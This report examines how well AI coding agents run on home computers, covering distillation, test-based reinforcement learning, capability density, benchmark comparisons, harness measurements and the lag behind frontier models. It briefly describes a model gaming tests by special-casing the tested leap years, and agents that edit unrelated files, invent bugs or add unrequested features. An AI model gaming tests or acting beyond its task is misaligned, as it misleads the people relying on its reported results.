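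In an example from Thinking Machines, a student model was asked how many ice cubes are left in a frying pan. It treated the question as pure arithmetic and didn't account for melting. The teacher, a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, gave the highest penalties to the words that began the wrong lines of reasoning. It gave almost no penalty to the wrong final answer, which followed from the earlier reasoning. The student therefore gets feedback on where it went wrong, as well as that it went wrong.

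On-policy distillation can take much less computing time than reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. In figures Thinking Machines cites from the Qwen team's technical report, a small model that had already learned from written solutions scored 55.0% on the 2024 AIME. Reinforcement learning raised its score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800. The 1,800 hours don't include the time needed to create the teacher model beforehand.

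Thinking Machines repeated the experiment and raised the score from 60% to 70% using about 77,000 problems. Its teacher was the finished Qwen3-8B, which worked slightly better in that role than the 32-billion-parameter model. The experiment therefore shows that the method transfers skills efficiently, but it does not show that a small model can take on the abilities of a much larger one.

The student has to be fairly competent already, because the teacher can grade only what the student writes and can't encourage the right approach if the student never tries it. Developers therefore usually start by training the student on written solutions. They can also use several teachers, sending each question to the specialist for that subject, as *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes. For agents, the teacher can grade one round at a time, given the history so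 far, as in *Muted Distillation* (2026).

### Tests as the reward

Developers can train a model on software tasks without a teacher, because a program can check the model's work. They put the model in an isolated copy of a project, give it a bug report and let it read files, edit them and run commands. When the model finishes, the training program runs the project's tests. The model gets a reward of 1 if its attempt passes and 0 otherwise.

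A common method has the model try the same task several times and compares the results:

credit for an attempt = its reward − average reward of the group

If two of eight attempts pass, the average score is 0.25. The two successful attempts each get a credit of 0.75, and the six failed ones each get −0.25. Training then makes the tokens in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed ones less likely. The model can discover solutions that no teacher showed it, and it learns from its own mistakes.

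The weakness is that a session of forty rounds yields only a single number, with no indication of which edit was the mistake. And if all eight attempts fail, every credit is zero and the model learns nothing. A model with a 1% chance of solving a task would learn nothing from 92% of groups of eight, compared with 17% for a model with a 20% chance. A small model therefore benefits from distillation first, so that it solves enough tasks to learn from the rest.

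A model can also pass tests without doing the job correctly. In the leap-year example, the tests covered 1900 and 2100, so a model could pass by treating only those two years as exceptions, and the calendar would still wrongly accept 29 February 2200. Developers need tests that the model can't see or easily satisfy in this way.

Reinforcement learning often improves a model by teaching it to work for longer. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) argues that this training makes harder tasks possible largely because the model learns to use longer reasoning and more tool calls productively. A data centre can handle the extra computation more easily than a home machine. Alibaba allowed up to three hours per task on Terminal-Bench 2.0, and an agent on slower hardware would get less done in that time.

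### How fast does the required size fall?

Xiao and colleagues tried to measure how much capability developers fit into each parameter. They trained six small reference models, with 5 million to 800 million parameters, and estimated how large a model of this kind would have to be to reach any given score. A model's "capability density" compares that size with its own:

density = parameters the reference model would need ÷ actual parameters

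A 3-billion-parameter model has a density of 2 if it scores as high as a 6-billion-parameter reference model would. The highest density among 29 open models, tested on general knowledge, reasoning, maths and short programs, doubled about every 3.3 months. At that rate, the number of parameters needed to reach a given score would fall about twelvefold a year. For example, MiniCPM-1-2.4B, released four months after Mistral-7B, matched its performance with 35% of the parameters.

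The "densing law" is extrapolated from reference models with less than a billion parameters and from tests that were short exercises, not agent tasks. Xiao and colleagues also found that pruned and distilled models usually had a lower density than the models they came from. That finding dates from 2024, before most of the methods above were in wide use, but it suggests that better original training accounts for much of the trend.

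In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) collected the cost of running models on three benchmarks between April 2024 and November 2025. Using the models that offered the best score for their price at the time, they estimated that the price of a fixed score fell five- to tenfold a year. To separate technical progress from competition, they looked only at open-weight models, which any company can host, and then divided out the fall in hardware prices. The remaining decline was about threefold a year.

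Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, used five benchmarks and found that the price of a given level of performance falls thirteenfold per year. The decline is 75-fold a year at first and slows to 4.7-fold after two years. They suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new level of performance, before competitors catch up. A home user gains nothing from the part of the decline that comes from losing this premium.

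Estimates of the decline in computation needed to train a model to a fixed score are even less certain. They range from about threefold a year, counting only the initial training on text, to between 16- and 60-fold for finished models from 2023 to 2025. The higher figures depend on which model reached each score with the least computation, so one unusual model can change them a lot. They also exclude the computation used to train a distilled model's teacher.

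Price and training cost are poor guides to what fits on a home machine. A company can lower its price by batching more requests or using a mixture of experts with fewer active parameters, but neither reduces the memory a model needs. Density, meaning a model's capability relative to its parameter count, is a better guide, but no one has shown that it grows as fast on long agent tasks as on other tasks.

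All these measures also rely on benchmarks, and Epoch AI warns that distilled models tend to do disproportionately well on them. It considers such models more brittle, meaning that they fail more easily when a task differs from those they were trained on. It also expects that a model below some size can't be a good general agent, however well it is distilled, but that size is unknown.

### Facts take up space

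Shrinking a model affects its skills and its knowledge of facts differently. A model can use the same debugging procedure in thousands of projects, but it has to store the founding year of an obscure contest because it can't work that out from anything else it knows. In controlled experiments, Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, found that models can store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. By that measure, a 27-billion-parameter model can store at most 6.75 GB of facts, and Kimi K3.1 Pro at most 700 GB.

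*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested whether newer models store facts more efficiently. Its 1,400 questions span seven levels of obscurity and include when a little-known museum opened and what a particular computer scientist works on. If the densing law applied to facts, scores at a given model size should have risen by about 1.3 percentage points a month. Across 100 open-weight models, they rose by 0.13 points a month, too little to distinguish from zero. For mixture-of-experts models, total parameters predicted the score better than active parameters.

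The paper had serious flaws. Li later acknowledged that AI agents had produced it in about four days and that it came out too early. In *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, two other researchers reran the analysis and found that 131 of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. The original paper had used the test to estimate the sizes of closed models, and correcting these problems cut the largest estimates from around 10 trillion parameters to around 1.5 trillion. But the finding that factual recall hadn't improved for models of the same size held up in every check.

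Qwen3.6-27B beat the 397-billion-parameter model at coding, but the older model very likely still knows more rare facts. For a coding agent, these might include the options of a seldom-used library or a bug in one old version of a database. Popular programming languages come up so often in training that even a small model knows them well.

Facts can be stored outside fast memory, though. A lookup table on the drive, like the one in Qwen4-35B-A3B, could give a small model more knowledge without a larger graphics card.

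### Can search make up for missing knowledge?

An agent can look up what it doesn't know, but very small models often fail to use what they find. In *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, Pandey (2026) tested models with 360 million to 8 billion parameters by giving them passages that were certain to contain the answer. On questions they couldn't answer alone, models under 7 billion parameters still failed 85 to 100% of the time. The passages also caused the models to get wrong 42 to 100% of the questions they had previously answered correctly.

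Small models also tend not to search when they should. *Search, Do not Guess* found that Qwen3-1.7B often made up facts instead of looking them up. The remedy was to train the model to always search for essential information before answering, even when it seems able to answer from memory. This makes the agent slower but prevents it from copying a larger model's confidence.

*Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications* (2026) tested models on 250 questions about nuclear fusion. A literature-search tool raised Gemma 4's average score from 34.7 to 48.5, mainly by reducing serious physics errors. A different tool raised the score to 49.4. GPT-5.4, a closed model, gained much less because it already had more of the relevant knowledge. Gemma still scored below the four best models, so missing knowledge explained only part of the gap.

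How a model receives knowledge can matter more than its size. In *Narrow and Deep* (2026), agents answered questions about an industrial plant. A 9-billion-parameter model with a structured description of the plant in its prompt scored higher than the largest model without one. Giving the models a tool to search the plant's documents instead worked less well for every model. A tool for querying the structured description helped only the models that used it and read the results.

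The owner of a home machine can apply this by putting a project's notes or a library's manual into the agent's input. On an RTX 5090, 20,000 tokens of notes would add 1.3 GB to Qwen3.8-27B's KV cache and take at least five seconds to process. That is little overhead if the notes contain what the task requires. Adding notes doesn't help when nobody knows in advance which obscure fact the agent will need, and an agent with no knowledge of a bug may not search for it.

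### Are small models enough for most agent work?

Belcak and colleagues at Nvidia argue in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) that developers overuse large models. Most agents send every request to one general-purpose model in a data centre, although many requests are for fairly simple tasks, such as choosing a tool, filling in its arguments or summarising a log. A small model can learn these narrow tasks, and the paper outlines a procedure for moving existing agents to small models.

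*Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), a survey, similarly recommends small models as the default and large ones as a fallback for difficult reasoning, long documents and safety-critical decisions. According to the survey, agents lose time coordinating tools and waiting for data more often than they fail for lack of broad knowledge.

Developers can use distillation and practice to teach small models to call tools and edit code, skills that depend less on rare facts. Research on very small models and search gives reason for caution about models with a few billion parameters, but models like Qwen3.6-27B are far more capable.

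The main objection is that a few hard steps can decide whether the whole task succeeds. Suppose a task has 36 routine steps and 4 hard ones, and any mistake makes it fail. A small and a large model both always get the routine steps right, but the small model gets each hard step right 70% of the time and the large one 95%. The small model then gets 97% of all steps right but finishes only 24% of the tasks, while the large one finishes 81%.

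Handing the four hard steps to a larger model would solve this, but only if the agent can tell which steps are hard. A small model that guesses a fact instead of searching for it may be just as likely to attempt a hard step instead of asking for help. Unless the owner has a second, much bigger machine, the larger model also has to run in a data centre, which means the agent is no longer fully local.

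## How well do agents on home computers do real work?

By Alibaba's own figures, a model that fits on a gaming card does agent work about as well as a leading closed model from the spring of 2026. In the company's comparison, described earlier, Qwen3.8-27B scored 73.0 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 61.7 on SWE-bench Pro, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 78.2 and 53.4. Developers who run small models on their own machines report less impressive but still useful results.

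### What the tests ask

Terminal-Bench gives an agent a command line and a job, such as compiling an old program or repairing a server's settings. A script then checks whether the computer is in the right state. In SWE-bench Pro, the agent gets a copy of a real software project and a description of a bug or a missing feature. It has to change the code, often in several files, and passes if the project's tests then succeed.

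The two SWE-bench Pro scores are not directly comparable, because Opus's score comes from the original test and the small model's comes from Qwen's corrected version. Faulty tasks can cause correct solutions to be marked wrong, so Opus would probably score higher on the corrected version. Nobody has published how much higher, and the small model's eight-point lead could shrink or disappear.

The rest of the table is mixed. Opus leads 47.6 to 42.3 on NL2Repo-Bench, in which the agent writes a whole project from a description. Qwen blocked the commands that would have let an agent download the finished project. The small model leads 84.3 to 72.7 on OSWorld-Verified, in which the agent uses ordinary desktop programs. It also leads 79.0 to 63.8 on QwenSWEBench, but that is Alibaba's in-house test and may resemble the tasks Alibaba trains on.

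By August, several closed models were well ahead of Opus 4.6. Qwen published scores for three of them alongside its largest model, which has 2.4 trillion parameters:

| Test | Qwen3.8-27B | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 73.0 | 84.6 | 84.6 | 88.8 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 61.7 | 69.2 | 80.0 | 64.6 |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 42.2 | 59.0 | 70.0 | 73.0 |

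DeepSWE, another test of coding agents, shows the widest gaps and separates models that score similarly on other tests. Qwen3.6-27B, the April model, gets 87% of its successor's score on SWE-bench Pro, but on DeepSWE it solves only 13.3% of tasks, less than a third of its successor's score. For someone with difficult work to delegate, the DeepSWE column is more informative than the other two.

### Results from other testers

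Rival developers ran many of the other published tests of models this size. In Qwen's tests, the dense open-weight model Muse Glimmer-30B scored 51.7 on Terminal-Bench and 51.2 on SWE-bench Pro, below even Qwen3.6-27B on both. Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) presents a 26-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model that scores 48.2 on DeepSWE, six points more than Qwen3.8-27B. Most of the model's weights have been in a 4-bit format since training, so its scores apply to the 20 GB file that people run at home. In one demonstration the model built a playable flight simulator in a few minutes on a 48 GB MacBook Pro with no internet connection.

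Botmonster Tech's *Can Inkling 2 Mini replace Qwen 27B for local coding?* (2026) also reports the launch scores, in which Inkling 2 Mini beats Qwen3.8-27B on six of eight tests. One of the six is a hard version of SWE-bench Pro, where it leads 77.9 to 73.8, but that version has only 51 tasks, so the lead is about two tasks. It loses on Terminal-Bench, 71.6 to 73.0, and on AutomationBench-AA, 41.8 to 48.2. Thinking Machines notes that the set-ups in its comparison varied between models.

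The first independent test of real coding work ranked Inkling 2 Mini below Qwen3.8-27B because Inkling read the code but didn't edit any files. Other early testers described the same behaviour. Botmonster Tech points to the model's weak scores on long conversations (50.0% on MultiChallenge) and on instructions with many conditions (33.4% on ComplexConstraints). An agent session requires both abilities, since the model has to keep following rules about files, tests and style over dozens of rounds.

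Gemma 4 did badly in tests by the software company EPAM, which used the Pi harness for jobs such as starting an application and checking that it worked. On a local machine, a 4-bit copy of Gemma-4-26B-A4B failed every task, even though it fitted entirely in graphics memory and processed more than 1.5 million input tokens. A 4-bit copy of the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 crashed partway through its runs. Google's hosted copy of the 26B model was more stable, but it looped, invented bugs and edited unrelated files. So compression and local software may explain the crashes, but not all of the bad judgement. EPAM rated a local Qwen model as viable but below the best hosted models.

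Models can also score lower on public leaderboards than in their developers' own tests. AI Productivity's *Qwen3.6-35B Beats Gemini 2.5 Pro* reports that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored 24.6% on the public leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.0, slightly above Qwen3-Coder-480B's 23.9%, though that model has about 14 times as many parameters. But Alibaba reported 59.3% on the same version of the test for Qwen3.6-27B, the dense model of the same generation. The dense model is probably better at this kind of work, but probably not by 35 points. Alibaba allowed up to three hours per task, and differences in time limits and harnesses could account for much of the remaining gap.

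Qwen4-35B-A3B came out on 4 December 2026, so there is little independent evidence of how well it works. *Qwen 4 (Qwen4-35B-A3B)* (Aleinikov, 2026) lists speeds of 60 to 77 tokens per second on a Mac, which is fast enough for comfortable use. The model's score of 61.8 on DeepSWE would put it ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, but nobody has yet shown that a compressed copy on a home computer can match that score.

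### Why server scores may not carry over to a laptop

Home set-ups usually have room for much less text than the 256K tokens Qwen allowed in its coding tests. Kilo's *The Best Local Coding Models for Any Setup* puts the limit on a 32 GB Mac at about 64K for one model of this class, and Quesma, a software company, also used 64K for Qwen3.6-27B on a MacBook. Inkling 2 Mini accepts up to a million tokens, but the example command in Unsloth's *Inkling 2 Mini* sets aside room for 32K.

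A 32K-token context window can be too small even for one step. In its in-house coding test, Qwen let the model write up to 32,768 tokens in a single response, and a response that long would fill the entire window. After the harness drops or summarises old material to make room, the agent may reread a file or try a fix it has already rejected.

A model run at home is usually also compressed, which can cause more mistakes. It runs more slowly too, which matters when an agent writes a lot. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, found that Qwen3.8-27B writes about 110,000 tokens per task on average and takes 38.2 minutes, or roughly 48 tokens per second (*Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer*, 2026). At the maximum speeds calculated earlier, writing that much would take at least 18 minutes on an RTX 5090 and more than two hours on a Strix Halo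 desktop. At 10 tokens per second, typical of a 24 GB laptop, it would take about three hours.

Inkling 2 Mini wrote more, about 152,000 tokens per task, but needed only 9.0 minutes. Botmonster Tech collected users' measurements of its speed on home computers, which range from 27 tokens per second on a Strix Halo machine to 613 on an RTX 5090. The speed depends heavily on software. On one pair of RTX 3090 cards, llama.cpp reached 50 tokens per second, while a modified version of vLLM reached between 183 and 328. The standard version of vLLM doesn't support the model on cards that old. A new design can therefore run well below its potential speed on home computers for months.

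### Nine harnesses on one MacBook

*Nine coding harnesses vs. your laptop*, by the developer nasutton (September 2026), is the most detailed test under home conditions. It ran Qwen3.8-27B, compressed to 3 bits, in llama.cpp on an M4 MacBook Pro with 24 GB of memory, which left room for 32,768 tokens. The model attempted eight Python exercises from the practice site Exercism three times in each of nine harnesses, always with the same one-sentence instruction. Each attempt had a 20-minute limit, and nobody approved or corrected anything while it ran.

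| Harness | First prompt (tokens) | First wait | Typical later wait | Passed, of 24 | Hit the time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mini-swe-agent | 1,171 | 12 s | 3.6 s | 11 | 14 |
| Pi | 2,008 | 22 s | 1.3 s | 19 | 7 |
| chad | 2,563 | 26 s | 0.8 s | 24 | 0 |
| Cline | 5,876 | 64 s | 9.9 s | 17 | 0 |
| Codex | 7,804 | 88 s | 9.6 s | 19 | 5 |
| dsh | 8,052 | 94 s | 2.2 s | 18 | 0 |
| Goose | 9,617 | 110 s | 1.0 s | 22 | 3 |
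| Crush | 16,263 | 200 s | 1.8 s | 18 | 8 |
| OpenCode | 18,046 | 226 s | 4.6 s | 15 | 13 |

The laptop processes about 90 tokens of input per second, so each thousand tokens of instructions and tool descriptions in the first prompt adds about 11 seconds before the model starts to write. OpenCode's prompt takes almost four minutes, nearly a fifth of the time allowed for the exercise. A data-centre chip that processes 10,000 tokens per second would take 1.8 seconds.

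The prompt also stays in memory. OpenCode's prompt takes up 55% of the 32,768 tokens and leaves 14,722 for the work, while Pi's leaves 30,760. If each round adds 1,500 tokens, as in the earlier example, OpenCode has room for nine rounds and Pi for twenty.

Waits were much shorter after the first round because the engine reused 94–100% of its earlier processing. But the slowest tenth of later waits still lasted at least 19 to 52 seconds, depending on the harness. Some harnesses also sent the model extra requests, such as to write a session title or summary. Crush made 51 of these over its 24 attempts, OpenCode 33 and dsh 24. A data centre can easily process them in parallel, but on a laptop they compete with the agent for the same chip. With OpenCode and Crush, the model sometimes handled two requests at once.

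Across all nine harnesses, 163 of the 216 attempts passed, or about three quarters, which is not high for exercises that nasutton calls trivial. Fifty attempts reached the 20-minute time limit. At 8 tokens per second, a typical speed once waiting is included, an agent can generate only 9,600 tokens in that time, and a single long stretch of reasoning can use them all. At least ten of the fifty had already produced a solution that passed, since for five harnesses the passes and timeouts add up to more than the 24 attempts made with each. A harness that ran the tests itself and stopped at the first success would have ended those attempts sooner.

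The results only partly support the idea that harnesses built for local models do better. nasutton designed chad, the only harness with a perfect score, for this model on Apple chips. A version of chad with a different engine, built on Apple's MLX framework, cut the first wait to 4.7 seconds and raised the overall speed to 12.4 tokens per second, but it passed 21 of 24 and hit the time limit three times. The harness with the shortest prompt, mini-swe-agent, passed the fewest exercises, and Goose passed more than Pi with a prompt almost five times as long. With 24 attempts each, many of these differences could be due to chance, and nasutton warns against treating the passes as a ranking. The waiting times are firmer evidence because they follow directly from the length of the prompt.

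Popularity is a poor guide to choosing a lightweight harness. The investor Tunguz counted the tools named in an online discussion about replacing Claude or GPT with a local model for daily coding. Pi came first with 49% of mentions and OpenCode second with 45%, and Tunguz described both as lightweight harnesses designed for local use. On nasutton's laptop, Pi was lightweight, but OpenCode had the longest prompt of the nine harnesses.

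The fit between model and harness may matter as much as the length of the prompt. Raschka's *Using Local Coding Agents* cites a comparison in which a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model coded best in Qwen-Code, Alibaba's own harness. A model trained inside one harness learns that harness's tools and formats, and may work less well in others. Small changes to a harness can also help. In tests by Jang and colleagues, reminders about available tools improved the performance of a 4-bit Gemma model.

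### Twenty-one minutes for a drawing

Even with a short prompt, an agent can be slow because of how much the model reasons. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things*, ran a 17 GB 4-bit copy of the model on two machines with 128 GB of memory each, a MacBook Pro with an M5 Max chip and Nvidia's desk-sized DGX Spark. Willison asked for code that draws a pelican riding a bicycle. The first attempts failed because reasoning filled LM Studio's default window of 8,192 tokens. With the full window, the model finished in 21 minutes and wrote 22,276 tokens of reasoning for 3,223 tokens of drawing code.

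The drawing was the best pelican on a bicycle that Willison had got from a local model. The bicycle's frame had the right shape and the pelican's wings reached the handlebars, but Willison didn't think it was worth the wait. With reasoning switched off, the model finished in 137 seconds, but the frame was wrong and the pelican's feet missed the pedals. The slower version, with reasoning on, would have taken over 40 minutes on nasutton's laptop and wouldn't have fitted in memory alongside OpenCode's prompt.

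The model also did more than Willison asked. When he asked for a circle, it spent several minutes reasoning about colour schemes and then produced an animated design. When he asked for a web page that draws labelled boxes on a photo, it built a working tool from a single prompt but added extra features, such as a built-in demonstration scene. Such additions matter more in a software project, where each one is more code to read and maintain.

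Qwen3.8-27B has three levels of reasoning effort and uses the highest by default. Willison recommends starting with the lowest, or with none. Qwen's warning that too little reasoning can lead to failures and retries is a fair objection, but retries may still be cheaper:

expected time until success = time per attempt ÷ chance of success

By this formula, attempts of 137 seconds are better than attempts of 21 minutes unless the shorter ones succeed less than about a ninth as often. The formula assumes that each attempt starts afresh and that a set of tests, or something similar, can recognise a success. A person who has to inspect every attempt may well prefer one slow, good result. The same may be true if the agent changes files as it works, because someone has to undo the changes from each failed attempt.

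Pedal Assist Coding quotes Willison's overall verdict that performance is "the only thing holding this back from being a daily driver". It also reports no obvious difference after trying a smaller 4-bit file in the hope of more speed.

### Satisfied and dissatisfied users

Two experienced developers published accounts of local agents in June 2026, before Qwen3.8-27B existed. One of them, Boykis, ran Gemma-4-26B-A4B on a Mac with 64 GB of memory and was impressed. Boykis's personal impression, not a measurement, was that the results had about 75% of the accuracy and speed of frontier models. The agent split a script into modules, corrected type hints (notes in the code about what kind of data each function expects), wrote unit tests, proofread blog posts and set up a basic project for a recommendation system from scratch. Boykis adds that none of these tasks was groundbreaking and that much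 of the use was looking things up.

The same Gemma model failed all of EPAM's tasks. Boykis and EPAM both used the Pi harness, so the difference in results probably comes from the tasks. Boykis gave the agent short tasks with a clear result and read the output. EPAM's tasks required the agent to operate an application over many steps and decide whether something was broken.

Ellis (2026) gives a critical account in *Local Qwen isn't a worse Opus, it's a different tool*. Ellis, who runs a small software company, found Qwen3.6-27B valuable but wouldn't trust it without supervision. The worst problems were endless loops and made-up facts, which Ellis says are most common when people compress the model to fit consumer hardware. Ellis ran it on an RTX 6000 Pro, a professional card with far more memory than any gaming card, so the owner of a 24 GB card should expect these problems more often. Alimaskina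 and colleagues measured similar loops in heavily compressed models, though most home users compress far less.

Ellis also explains why high benchmark scores didn't lead to trust. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen3.6-27B scored 77.2 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 88.6, so the local model failed twice as many tasks, though some enthusiasts describe it as 12% behind. The test consists of Python issues from well-known public projects, and model developers can tune for it. Ellis's company writes networking and infrastructure software in Go, where many operations run at once and a change in one place can break something far away, so a model's score on ordinary Python is weak evidence of how well it will handle that code.

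Georgi Gerganov, who created llama.cpp, gives an account closer to Boykis's. In a comment reposted by Willison (2026), Gerganov describes using Qwen3.6-27B almost daily for a month and a half, on a Mac with an M2 Ultra chip or a desktop with an RTX 5090. Gerganov used it for "small mundane tasks" that help someone who maintains a large project. Gerganov stripped the Pi harness of everything optional and gave it only a short system prompt, a choice that nasutton's measurements support. Gerganov has an obvious stake in local models and more skill at setting them up than most users.

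### Which jobs can an agent finish alone?

The jobs that small local agents complete unattended are short, easy to check, and rarely require the agent to remember much. They include single functions with tests, small web tools built from one description, and mechanical edits such as adding type hints. Even these jobs need a limit on time or tokens, because an agent stuck in a loop will otherwise run all night. In nasutton's test, unattended agents failed a quarter of their simple exercises on a small laptop. A faster machine with a 4-bit copy of the model and a larger context window should do better, though no equally careful test of such a setup has appeared.

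Long changes across many files still need a person, as does work where the tests cover little of what could go wrong. Part of that person's job is to notice failures that produce no error message. An agent may read the code and stop without making an edit, like Inkling 2 Mini, or it may add a feature nobody wanted. A harness could catch the first failure by checking whether any file has changed, but catching the second requires someone who knows what the software is for.

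Supervision also means restricting what the agent can access. Boykis runs every session inside a Docker container, an isolated environment on the same computer, so that the agent can't wipe files elsewhere on the disk. The agent can use the command line there but can't browse the web. This makes mistakes easy to undo, so it is more reasonable to leave the agent alone with a task it may fail.

When a person checks each step, the quality of the model can matter less than benchmarks suggest. Mikael (2026), in *Local LLM Development is here?*, reports that a cheap commercial model is good enough for this way of working, because more expensive ones improve neither the speed nor the quality of the finished code. Mikael therefore tried Qwen4-35B-A3B on a real task that involved both a user interface and server code, and that was expected to take one to two hours with the usual commercial tools.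 Working this way removes much of an agent's appeal, since someone has to stay at the keyboard. It also makes a slow machine a bigger problem, because that person has to wait or switch to something else while the model reads or reasons.

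## How far behind the frontier are models that run at home?

The best open-weight models are too big for home machines, so models that run at home are further behind the frontier than open-weight models as a whole. The open-weight lag is the time between a closed model reaching a score and any open-weight model matching it. The consumer-hardware lag is the time between a closed model reaching a score and a model that fits consumer hardware matching it, so it includes the open-weight lag.

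On broad indexes, open-weight models trailed the frontier by about two to five months for most of 2026, and models that run on consumer hardware trailed it by roughly five to ten. Open-weight models are further behind on tests with secret questions, and consumer-hardware models probably are too.

### Counting the days

Raschka takes the day an open-weight model's weights became public and looks back to the first day a publicly available closed model had matched or beaten its score:

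lag at release = date the weights became public − date a closed model first reached that score

Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on 4 November 2026, scored 337 on Artificial Analysis' Progress Index, a measure of general ability. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level on 1 September, so the lag at release was 64 days. By 3 December no open-weight model had scored higher, and the lag had grown to the 93 days mentioned earlier.

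The lag grows by one day every day until an open-weight model sets a new record, so a model's lag is smallest on the day it launches. Lags at launch vary widely. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind the frontier, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 and Kimi K3 was 95. Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when its weights came out on 1 December.

All these figures give the age of the closed model that open-weight models can now match. Open-weight models may take more or less time than that to match today's best closed models.

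### Putting different tests on one scale

Comparing models from different years is difficult because testers replace old tests once most models pass them. Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, for example, combines whichever tests the firm currently considers useful. Qwen3.8-27B scored 52 on the index in August 2026 and 20 on a later version with much harder tests. The same model scores 79.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 5.6% on Terminal-Bench 4.1.

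The Progress Index avoids this problem with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of each test along with the ability of each model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a similar method, which Epoch AI uses for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). A common formula in item response theory is:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

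Suppose the slope is 0.1 for two tests. Model A gets 50% on the easier test, so its ability equals the test's difficulty, and we can set both at 100. Model B gets 88% on that test, so its ability is 120. B gets 50% on the harder test, so that test's difficulty is also 120. A newer model, C, takes only the harder test and gets 88%, which puts its ability at 140. We can compare A and C even though they have no test in common, because B took both tests.

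Comparisons of ECI scores are only as reliable as the tests that the models share, and new results change old scores. In October 2025, Epoch AI described OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 as about 7 ECI points apart, but they are 2.7 points apart in the table it published in May 2026.

Small errors in a score can change the lag by months. In the May table, Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model released on 20 April 2026, scores 151.6, with a margin of error from Epoch AI of 148 to 159. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had passed 151.6 on 18 November 2025, so the lag is at least 153 days. If Kimi K2.6 had scored 1.6 points lower, GPT-5, released in August 2025, would have counted as a match, and the lag would have been at least 256 days. The average lag over many models is therefore more reliable than the lag of any one model.

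### From the best closed model to the best open-weight model

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lagged the frontier by an average of three months. In May 2026, it put the average lag at four months for the period since January, with an average gap of 8 points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* tracked 324 open-weight models on one version of the Intelligence Index and counted only the 23 that set a record for open-weight models when they came out. In June 2026, the newest of these, GLM-5.2, was 3.4 months behind, and the lag at release had ranged from 2.2 to 9.8 months.

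The lag is longer on individual benchmarks, especially those with private questions. Around mid-2026, open-weight models were four to six months behind on nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on eight private ones. These estimates come from about 110 cases in which an open-weight model passed a score that a closed model had passed earlier. On cybersecurity tasks, Epoch AI found a lag of six to seven months.

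A likely reason for the difference between public and private tests is that developers can train on public questions, or very similar ones, deliberately or by accident. All developers can do this, but it may matter more for makers of open-weight models, because the big closed laboratories have more customers and more varied data to learn from, and so less need to use benchmarks as a guide. If so, the lag on everyday work could be even longer than on private tests, since developers also train on the kinds of task that private tests contain.

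Other factors may make the lag look larger on private tests. People who run these tests usually avoid sending the questions to a Chinese developer's own service, and the outside hosts they use instead sometimes run the model with subtle faults that lower its score. OpenAI had access to part of FrontierMath, one of the private tests, which could have helped its closed models reach high scores early. All three reasoning benchmarks in the comparison were also private, so open-weight models may just be further behind in reasoning.

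The estimates also include only scores that open-weight models have already matched. Suppose a closed model passes 80% on a test in January and 85% in February. An open-weight model passes 80% in June, but none has passed 85% by December. The comparison records a five-month lag at 80% and omits the gap at 85%, which has already lasted ten months. Omitting unclosed gaps keeps figures from different years comparable, but it makes them a poor forecast of how long the current gap will last.

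Luck, by contrast, lengthens the measured lag. The first model to pass a score often had a slightly lucky result, and closed models get more chances at an early pass because testers usually try more of them than open-weight models.

The sources also disagree about whether the lag is growing. On individual benchmarks, it was shortest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and has grown since. But Raschka's figures put R1 further behind at its release than Kimi K3 or Kimi K3.1 Pro, and yaroslavvb's shortest lag, 2.2 months, is for DeepSeek V4 Pro, from April 2026. If tuning to public tests has become more common, it could explain some of this disagreement. There is fairly good evidence that broad indexes understate the open-weight lag, but mixed evidence that it is growing.

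### From there to a home machine

In its August 2025 analysis, Epoch AI estimated that models that run on a single top gaming card trail the frontier by 6 to 12 months. It warned that the real lag might be somewhat longer, because developers of small models are more likely to optimise them for particular benchmarks.

Qwen3-30B-A3B-2507, one of the models in Epoch AI's data, came out on 29 July 2025 and scored 53 on the Intelligence Index of that time. OpenAI's o3-mini had reached 55 on 30 January, 180 days earlier. Epoch AI also used a science test, a knowledge test and a site where people vote for the better of two answers. On all three, OpenAI's o1 had passed the Qwen model's score by 5 December 2024, a lag of 236 days. The lag is shorter on the Intelligence Index because o1 scored 52 there, one point below the Qwen model.

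The lag combines the wait for an open-weight model to match a closed one with the further wait for one small enough to run at home. For example, Alibaba's hosted version of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a model that fits on a 24 GB graphics card at 4 bits, scored 144.9 in Epoch AI's May table. OpenAI's closed o3 had passed that score by 16 April 2025. An open-weight model with 235 billion parameters, from Alibaba's Qwen3 series, passed it 100 days later, on 25 July. The 35-billion-parameter model came out 215 days after that, on 25 February 2026. The total lag was 315 days, or just over ten months, and more than two thirds of it was the wait for a smaller model.

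The middle date is uncertain. A later Epoch AI page, *Qwen 3.5 Flash (hosted 35B-A3B)*, lists the small model at 144 points and an open-weight Alibaba model from 25 July 2025 at 143, so the July model would no longer count as matching the small model.

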